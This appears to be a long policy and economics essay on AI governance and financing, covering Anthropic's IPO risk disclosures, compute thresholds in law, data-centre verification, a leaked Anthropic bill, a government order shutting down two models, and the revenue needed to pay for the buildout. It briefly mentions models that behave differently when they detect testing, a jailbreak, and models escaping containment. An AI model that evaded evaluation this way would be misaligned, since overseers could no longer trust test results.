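EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Shareholders who buy after reading this warning will find it harder to complain that a delay took them by surprise.

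Disclosure does not oblige the company to reduce any of these risks. It can protect a company that does nothing about them, because investors cannot easily claim that the company hid a danger it described at length. The regulator does not vouch for the contents either. The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

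Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both views are reasonable, because the warnings go much further than other companies' but are mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. The State of AI predicted that blunt language in the filing would help hostile lawyers and short sellers, while weak language would contradict what Anthropic's own researchers say in public.

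The length of the warnings is a poor measure of candour. Those in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public, but those of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum run to 50,400. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has 38 pages of them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that OpenAI has lawyers working on its own listing. OpenAI's filing will allow a more useful comparison.

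AI labs at companies that have long been publicly traded don't stand out for their reputation on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes a common ranking among people who work on AI safety, which puts Anthropic first, Google DeepMind level with OpenAI, and Meta below all three. This is only weak evidence against the idea that stock-market scrutiny makes labs much more careful, because AI safety has mattered little to Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders compared with advertising.

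### Whether investors, insurers and courts can price the risk

Investors could reward a careful lab by paying more for its shares, which would make its compute cheaper to finance. To do this, they need some idea of how likely a disaster is and how much it would cost them. The warnings that Ortutay, Mills and Nolan quote contain neither figure.

Shareholders also bear only part of the loss from a disaster. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and destroy Anthropic, a month's delay that cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to the world but only $965 million to shareholders (0.1% of the company's value). If the delay cost $1.1 billion in sales, shareholders would be better off without it, even though the benefit to the world would be about nine times the cost.

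Anthropic itself describes a further problem for careful labs, which is that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. Investors who fear such an incident would therefore lower their valuations of the whole industry and give a careful lab little credit. The risk of human extinction can't be sensibly priced, because no investor would survive to profit from having predicted it.

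There is little evidence on how investors behave. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion while its leaders were publicly warning of catastrophe, so the warnings did not deter them. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered the company's implied value by about 4% after news of its slower growth. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for the July incidents.

Insurers can discipline companies more directly, by charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them until they take precautions. This works only if insurers sell enough cover to influence how companies behave. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. A single copyright settlement with authors cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Kevin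 Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes losses for many customers at once. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, according to EconoFact. That gives shareholders a direct interest in avoiding lawsuits, but it removes the outside insurer who might have demanded better precautions. Courts can impose large costs, as the copyright case shows, when victims can prove they have already been harmed, but victims cannot collect more than the company owns.

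Insurers also need to tell careful labs from careless ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never developed a way to verify their customers' security. They learned to price the risk without reducing it. AI insurers would have a harder job if Anthropic is right that its own ability to measure alignment may decline. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. This would help insurers price common failures, but they would learn little from it about catastrophes that have never happened.

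## Whether expensive hardware makes AI easier or harder to govern

Investors and insurers have trouble pricing an AI catastrophe, so restraining frontier labs falls largely to governments. Expensive hardware could make this easier, because a company can't easily hide a gigawatt data centre and only a few suppliers make the chips inside it. It could also make it harder, because companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars have good reason to fight rules that would slow them down, and governments that want growth may not want to put that investment at risk.

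### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through compute. AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments struggle to track or restrict these. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one company is using it.

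Large groups of chips are easy to detect. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 20,000 H100s draw over 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A site that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and satellites can photograph it. A gigawatt site draws about 40 times as much power.

Whoever holds the chips can also shut a user out by cutting off network access. Each type of chip has a known speed, so a regulator who knows how many of each type are at a site can work out how much computation the site could do in a month.

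The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips on behalf of other companies, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Labs can now also use Google's and Amazon's chips, but TSMC makes those too. Since October 2022 the United States has used these bottlenecks to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

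Borrowing has made data-centre construction easier to track. The loans for Anthropic's data centres put the location, capacity and tenant of five sites on the public record. A company that builds with its own cash can keep more of these details private.

Chips are harder to track after they are sold. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Huang said he had not known about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. A seller's count shows only where the chips first went, which is why Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips.

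### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

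The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

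The formula used earlier for Grok 4 also gives the cost of a run at each threshold, given a current price per chip-hour. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. That is $2.03 an hour, close to the $2 assumed for Grok 4. Rental prices then rose about 30% in early 2026, to roughly $2.60.

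With H100s running at 25% of their peak speed:

10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 11.2 million chip-hours

| Law | Threshold | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.60 an hour | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 11 million | $29 million | $16–73 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 112 million | $290 million | $160–730 million |

The ranges assume 15–35% utilisation and prices 30% above the earlier range. A company that owns its chips might pay half as much, and newer chips do more computation per dollar than the H100.

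These costs make the thresholds practical, because a company that spends $290 million on a training run does so deliberately and can also afford to write a safety framework. Universities and most start-ups fall well below California's threshold. A $290 million run would have cost only 3% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026.

Revenue is a worse test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft that covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. A lab that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could have trained a frontier model without being covered.

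### How data centres could help verify a slowdown

Labs or countries that agreed to slow down would want to know that the others were doing so too. Sastry and colleagues compare this to arms control, and discuss several tools that could help. Put together, they might work like this:

1. Each party declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with satellite images, power supplies and a registry of chip sales.
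3. Monitoring equipment at each site reports what kind of work the chips are doing, without revealing customers' data or the lab's methods.
4. If a party is hiding a site or breaking the limits, the others can cut off its supply of chips.

Sastry and colleagues describe their policy ideas as exploratory. The monitoring in step 3 is probably the hardest part. The table shows how long groups of H100s would take to complete large training runs, again at 25% utilisation.

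| H100s | Power before cooling | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 15 months | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 7 weeks | 15 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 megawatts | 5 days | 7 weeks |

Someone evading the rules could perhaps hide 10,000 chips underground or inside a factory, but a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take them 13 years. Finishing in weeks would require a site too large to hide easily. Checking satellite images and power records could therefore do a lot to stop a secret project from matching the largest runs, at least until better algorithms reduced the compute it needed.

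Even at declared sites, training runs could be hard to detect. A million chips could finish a run at California's threshold in five days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss it. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers even from inside, since it relies heavily on inference.

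Most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI, and their owners would have to report on how customers use them. Sastry and colleagues warn that such reporting could violate people's privacy, and that a regulator's records of valuable compute would be a target for spies.

### Where compute rules fall short

A compute threshold for training runs doesn't count a lab's experiments. If final runs take a tenth of the lab's research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, a model just under California's threshold could take about ten times that much computation to develop. A limit on all the compute a lab uses for development would cover the experiments, but regulators would have to see much more of the lab's work. Labs might also learn to split one run among many smaller data centres, which Sastry and colleagues say could make training harder to detect.

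Compute used after pretraining matters more than it did in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback and other later improvements typically took much less compute than pretraining. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer a question. A model often does better if it writes more before answering, or if many copies work on the same problem. A lab could therefore stay below a training threshold and still get very strong results by using more compute on each task. Regulators could detect this at a large scale, because running a million agents takes a big data centre, but one person running a downloaded model would be almost impossible to spot.

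Imitators may never reach the thresholds. At the 2025 price of $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $225 million, more than MiniMax ($141 million) or Z.ai ($216 million) spent on all its research compute in a year, so probably neither trained a model that large that year. Each spent enough on final runs for about one model above the European threshold. Z.ai later developed the strongest open-weight model of October 2026. Its later runs may have been much larger, but its rise suggests that a company can get fairly close to the frontier before a law like California's would cover it.

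Thresholds also go out of date, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take under 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates a 60-fold yearly fall, which would shorten that to seven months. Meanwhile, frontier models are using more compute. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, but Grok 4 used five times that in 2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while the models below it become more capable. The European Commission can revise its threshold, and SB 53 requires yearly reviews of its definitions from 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out SB 53 to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

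Sastry and colleagues call training compute only "a high-level proxy" for capability. It works well for choosing which developers need closer attention, but regulators then have to test the models. The cost of hardware gives regulators the most control over the few companies at the frontier, and perhaps a few months' warning before others catch up.

### How money can make regulation harder

The more a company stands to lose from a rule, the more it can rationally spend to stop it. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay to a new model cost Anthropic $1.1 billion in sales. A $100 million political campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a delay by about nine percentage points.

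In August 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim's outlet, Transformer, expects AI money in the 2028 presidential election to far exceed what companies and donors spent on the 2026 midterms.

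Data centres only partly explain this spending. Venture capitalists also fund start-ups that own no data centres, and large software companies lobbied heavily long before the AI boom.

Wealthy investors do not always get the policies they want, either. In 2025 Republicans in the US Senate tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a committee rewrote the proposal to make certain broadband funds conditional on states accepting the ban. Many technology investors supported the ban and Amodei publicly opposed it. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

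Industry opposition may have had more effect on what the laws contain. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted towards transparency and away from legal liability, partly in response to the controversy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. These laws require a lab to explain how it manages risk but mostly let it decide how much risk to accept.

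Under the Great American AI Act, licensed outside organisations would have audited frontier developers. The industry group NetChoice objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that this could expose trade secrets. The draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size might embarrass a frontier lab but would barely affect its finances.

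### When governments depend on the industry

Governments have also acquired direct interests in the buildout, with the US government as the clearest example:

- Part-owner: in August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel.
- Recipient of sales revenue: the same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip there in return for 25%.
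- Lender: in November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for its data centres.
- Customer: in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Federal and state governments also support data centres more broadly. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for them and make federal land available. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

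The revenue-sharing deals are the most worrying for compute governance. Export controls are the main way the United States uses its position in the chip supply chain, and under these deals the government makes money when it relaxes the controls. The Intel stake matters less for now, because Intel makes few of the chips that frontier labs use.

Public money can also give a government more influence over labs, but the government may not use that influence to make AI safer. Anthropic lost its $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

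So far, the US government has resisted guaranteeing the labs' debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance. She soon withdrew the remark, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. If the government did guarantee the loans, it would lose money whenever its own rules made a lab less able to repay.

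Politicians have an incentive to avoid strict rules because growth and share prices have come to depend on AI spending, but there is little direct evidence that this incentive has changed a decision. In spring 2026 the White House withdrew a tougher draft of an executive order on AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that officials feared the draft would slow the US in its race with China. The final order, dated 2 June, barred mandatory licensing of AI models. Concern for the stock market may have played some part, but rivalry with China is enough to explain the change.

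### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Safety advocates had often seen the company as an ally, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described it as suddenly on the defensive.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the harm also had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, figures that match California's. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could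 have suspended a model.

Outside evaluators would have checked the labs' models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. Labs could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

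Hashim also criticised the court test, which would have required judges to consider how blocking a model could harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set new standards later, so Congress would have had to pass another law whenever the rules became outdated.

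Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply but does not accept it, and argues that a company that circulates a bill shows which compromise it would accept.

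The draft would have protected Anthropic's revenue, but the company had another motive. In June the government had abruptly forced it to withdraw its two best models. Any company treated that way would want a judge to review such orders, even if it had no investors to satisfy. Hashim accepts that this probably explains much of the draft, and credits the draft with better provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But wanting protection from arbitrary orders does not explain why the draft required no licence for the evaluators. A judge could also review an emergency order after it took effect, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model available in the meantime.

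Public criticism changed Anthropic's position within weeks. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Amodei then published a second essay on slowing AI development, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei argues that federal law should be a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. He also calls for risk assessments, audits, employee-like access for evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research, and measures to pace frontier AI development. His essay goes much further than the leaked draft, but the bills Anthropic backs in Congress will be a better guide to the company's position.

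### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order shows how quickly a government can act against one of the world's most valuable private companies. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

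Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models, Fable and Mythos, for everyone that night. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the letter. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

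Financial ties did not protect Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the order came after the chief executive of Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, warned the White House about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). At least five other companies also raised the alarm.

The order depended on central hosting more than on the cost of chips. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could turn them off within hours. No government could recall an open-weight model after people had downloaded it. Serving the largest models to many customers requires expensive servers, so high hardware costs probably help governments somewhat here.

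But the order was a poor example of safety regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it and that the evidence behind it was classified. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public account, thought the model was working as intended. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law that left developers unsure when the government might intervene again. The order also applied only to the models' use, so Anthropic could keep training their successors.

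### What Congress is considering

Congress moved slowly on AI for most of 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the three proposals had a date for a vote.

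Politicians' attitudes were nevertheless changing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the Trump administration's shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, officials had mostly dismissed the security risks and tried to override state laws. By December, a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

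Members of Congress had also made three much stronger proposals by 4 December. The table compares them with Anthropic's October draft, using the accounts by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | How the government can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the labs | The Commerce Secretary can block it | Allowed |
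| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The model needs approval first | Allowed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Allowed |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a court | Overridden in some areas |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals in Congress with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act combines emergency powers and civil penalties with due process for companies.

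It is also the first bill that would directly limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

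Expensive hardware would help regulators most in enforcing a limit on inputs such as compute. Capability tests can miss what a model is able to do, especially if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, but compute use leaves records at the lab, the cloud company and the chip supplier. If CAISI let each lab at most double its development compute each year, inspectors could compare the lab's reports with its cloud bills, and the lab could use its remaining chips to serve customers. The limit would have to cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as final training runs, and it would not restrict gains from better algorithms.

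The labs' existing contracts would make such a limit expensive for them. A lab that has agreed to pay for four times as much compute next year would still have to pay for all of it if a regulator allowed it only twice as much for development, so it would have a strong reason to seek exemptions. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by announcing the limit before the labs sign their next contracts.

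The three proposals are fairly good evidence that the size of the industry has not made strict regulation politically impossible. Their sponsors pressed ahead only weeks after Alphabet's record one-day fall, when fear of upsetting investors should have been strong. But sponsoring a bill is much less politically risky than passing one, and the labs and their investors will have more reason to lobby as a vote approaches.

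When the SAFE AI Act's measures take effect may matter as much as whether the bill has the votes to pass. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will be about 11 times bigger by then.

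## Whether the investment boom is overextended

Whether the labs can pay for what they have already ordered would affect how hard they fight a limit on compute. Some central bankers and economists suspect that technology companies are building more data centres than AI revenue will pay for. Anthropic and others reply that customers already want more computing than the industry can supply. Both could be right, because a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2030, and many of the contracts run well beyond 2030.

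### The warnings and the replies

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned about AI investment in its June 2026 annual report. According to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026), the BIS expects five hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. Its general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, said that competition for market share may already have caused over-investment, and that disappointing results from AI could end the boom abruptly.

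Competition can lead to overbuilding even if every company forecasts total demand correctly. If five cloud companies each build enough to serve 30% of the future market, together they have built enough for 150% of it.

The BIS is also concerned that much of the funding passes through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds that face looser rules than banks do, according to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026). In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned that instability could follow if investment, borrowing and expected profits run ahead of actual gains in productivity, according to *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (IANS, 2026). *IMF warns of potential AI bubble and mounting financial risks* (González, 2026) reports that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, named large technology companies' debts as one possible trigger for losses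 around the world.

These warnings are conditional. De Cos said that companies "may" have over-invested, and the IMF described what would happen if productivity disappointed. BIS economists pointed out that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it learns to improve itself and produce new ideas. In that case, forecasts based on railways or the internet would be too low.

Anthropic's accounts support the opposite case, that demand for compute exceeds supply. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. These rentals made up about half of its compute bill, and a company with idle chips would not have needed them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has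 already ordered.

However, the shortage comes partly from the labs' own research, which accounts for most of Anthropic's compute spending. Research pays off only if later models sell, so a lab's need for research chips is weaker evidence of lasting demand than paying customers waiting for compute.

### How much revenue the spending needs

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Spread evenly over five years, that is $146 billion a year. Suppose that the hardware takes half of what customers pay, and the other half covers staff, research, electricity, sales and profit. This corresponds to a gross margin of 50%, if hardware is the only direct cost. The companies then need

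$730 billion ÷ 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $292 billion of revenue a year

Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the assets | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year life, 50% margin | $146 billion | $292 billion |
| Three-year life | $243 billion | $487 billion |
| Seven-year life | $104 billion | $209 billion |
| 30% margin | $146 billion | $209 billion |
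| 70% margin | $146 billion | $487 billion |
| Investors require a 10% yearly return | $193 billion | $385 billion |
| Chips last five years and buildings 20 | $106 billion | $211 billion |

The row with a 10% return uses the same capital recovery method as the earlier estimate for a one-gigawatt site. This method counts investors' return as part of the cost of the assets, so the other half of revenue has to cover only the remaining expenses. The last row divides the $730 billion between chips and buildings in the same proportions as Epoch AI's model site. This is probably the most realistic treatment of asset life, since a substation lasts longer than five years.

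A critic can therefore arrive at nearly $500 billion and a defender at about $200 billion, both without absurd assumptions. But these figures cover only one year's spending. If the four companies spend $730 billion every year, by 2030 they will be paying for five years' worth of assets at once and, on the original assumptions, will need $1.46 trillion of revenue a year, well over 1% of today's world output.

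### How much revenue there is

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Their combined revenue is about $118 billion a year, or 40% of the $292 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis the two labs' combined revenue is nearer $138 billion. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to that total would count some money twice, because a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic then pays Amazon.

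OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to pay for all the data centres, though. At the end of 2025 they were using roughly 20% of the world's AI compute, and 20% of the $292 billion is $58 billion, about half of what they now earn. If they take 40% of the capacity built in 2026, their share is $117 billion, almost exactly what they earn.

That comparison may understate the revenue needed, because the cloud company and the lab each want a margin. If hardware accounted for only 30% of what the final customer paid, a 40% share of the new capacity would require $195 billion in revenue.

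The remaining capacity has to pay for itself through advertising, ordinary cloud computing, and Google's and Meta's own AI products. These companies don't report how much of their revenue depends on AI. Better recommendations can increase advertising sales without adding to what companies record as AI revenue. Over-investment in this capacity would reduce the profits of some very profitable companies, but it is unlikely to bankrupt them.

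Current revenue is a reasonable defence of what the hyperscalers spent in 2026, but it cannot yet justify several more years of spending at the same rate. If spending stays at $730 billion a year and Anthropic and OpenAI take 40% of the capacity, the two labs would need about $584 billion a year from customers by 2030. That is five times what customers pay them now and requires growth of 49% a year for four years. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year and OpenAI's almost threefold, but growth of 49% a year would still be extraordinary for companies that are already this large.

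### Why reports of Anthropic's commitments differ

Between late October and mid-November 2026, news reports gave Anthropic's compute commitments as $475 billion, $750 billion and $895 billion. The S-1 of 26 October left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own from the figures it did include. The company supplied the total a week later and has since updated it.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the narrowest total. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (Kahn, 2026) gives the next two, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the largest.

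| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), due even if Anthropic leaves the capacity unused |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all its main suppliers, including SpaceX's xAI |
| Up to $750 billion | The same cloud computing plus leases on chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November filing, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September |
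| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the 10 November filing |

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) warns that several categories in the first filing overlap, so their sum is not a reliable total. Even the largest figure leaves out some contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic estimates could cost another $150–175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity.

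The $895.4 billion is also spread over almost two decades. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of it in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion comes from agreements that include termination rights or depend on unmet conditions. Comparing $895 billion with one quarter's revenue of $17 billion therefore greatly overstates how financially stretched Anthropic is.

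### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic is roughly breaking even. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of honouring them rose with its valuation.

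The coming year's commitments are slightly larger than current revenue. A rough budget, using the third quarter's other costs, looks like this:

- committed compute and infrastructure: $70 billion
- other costs, including staff: $22 billion
- revenue if growth stops completely: $68 billion
- shortfall: $24 billion

Revenue would have to grow by about 12% a quarter to close that gap. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, which disappointed investors. Most customers can leave at short notice, and the $10.8 billion Anthropic had under contract in June would cover less than two months of the coming year's commitments.

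Anthropic has large reserves, however. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $81 billion when it went public in November. Together, these amounts come to about $228 billion.

After September 2027, the commitments rise to an average of $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, the reserves would last until about the middle of 2030. If revenue halved immediately and never recovered, they would last until the spring of 2029. In practice, Anthropic could get into financial difficulty sooner, because lenders might withdraw credit and investors would probably react before the money ran out. Buying compute beyond the existing contracts would also use up the reserves faster.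 Anthropic could make them last longer by using its termination rights and cutting research spending.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning a level of growth it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. Outsiders can't check how good those forecasts are. Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to roughly $105 billion at the end of 2025, when its annualised revenue was around $9 billion. Both have since grown about eightfold, so much more money is at stake, but the company has not become dramatically more cautious or more reckless relative to its size.

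### OpenAI's losses

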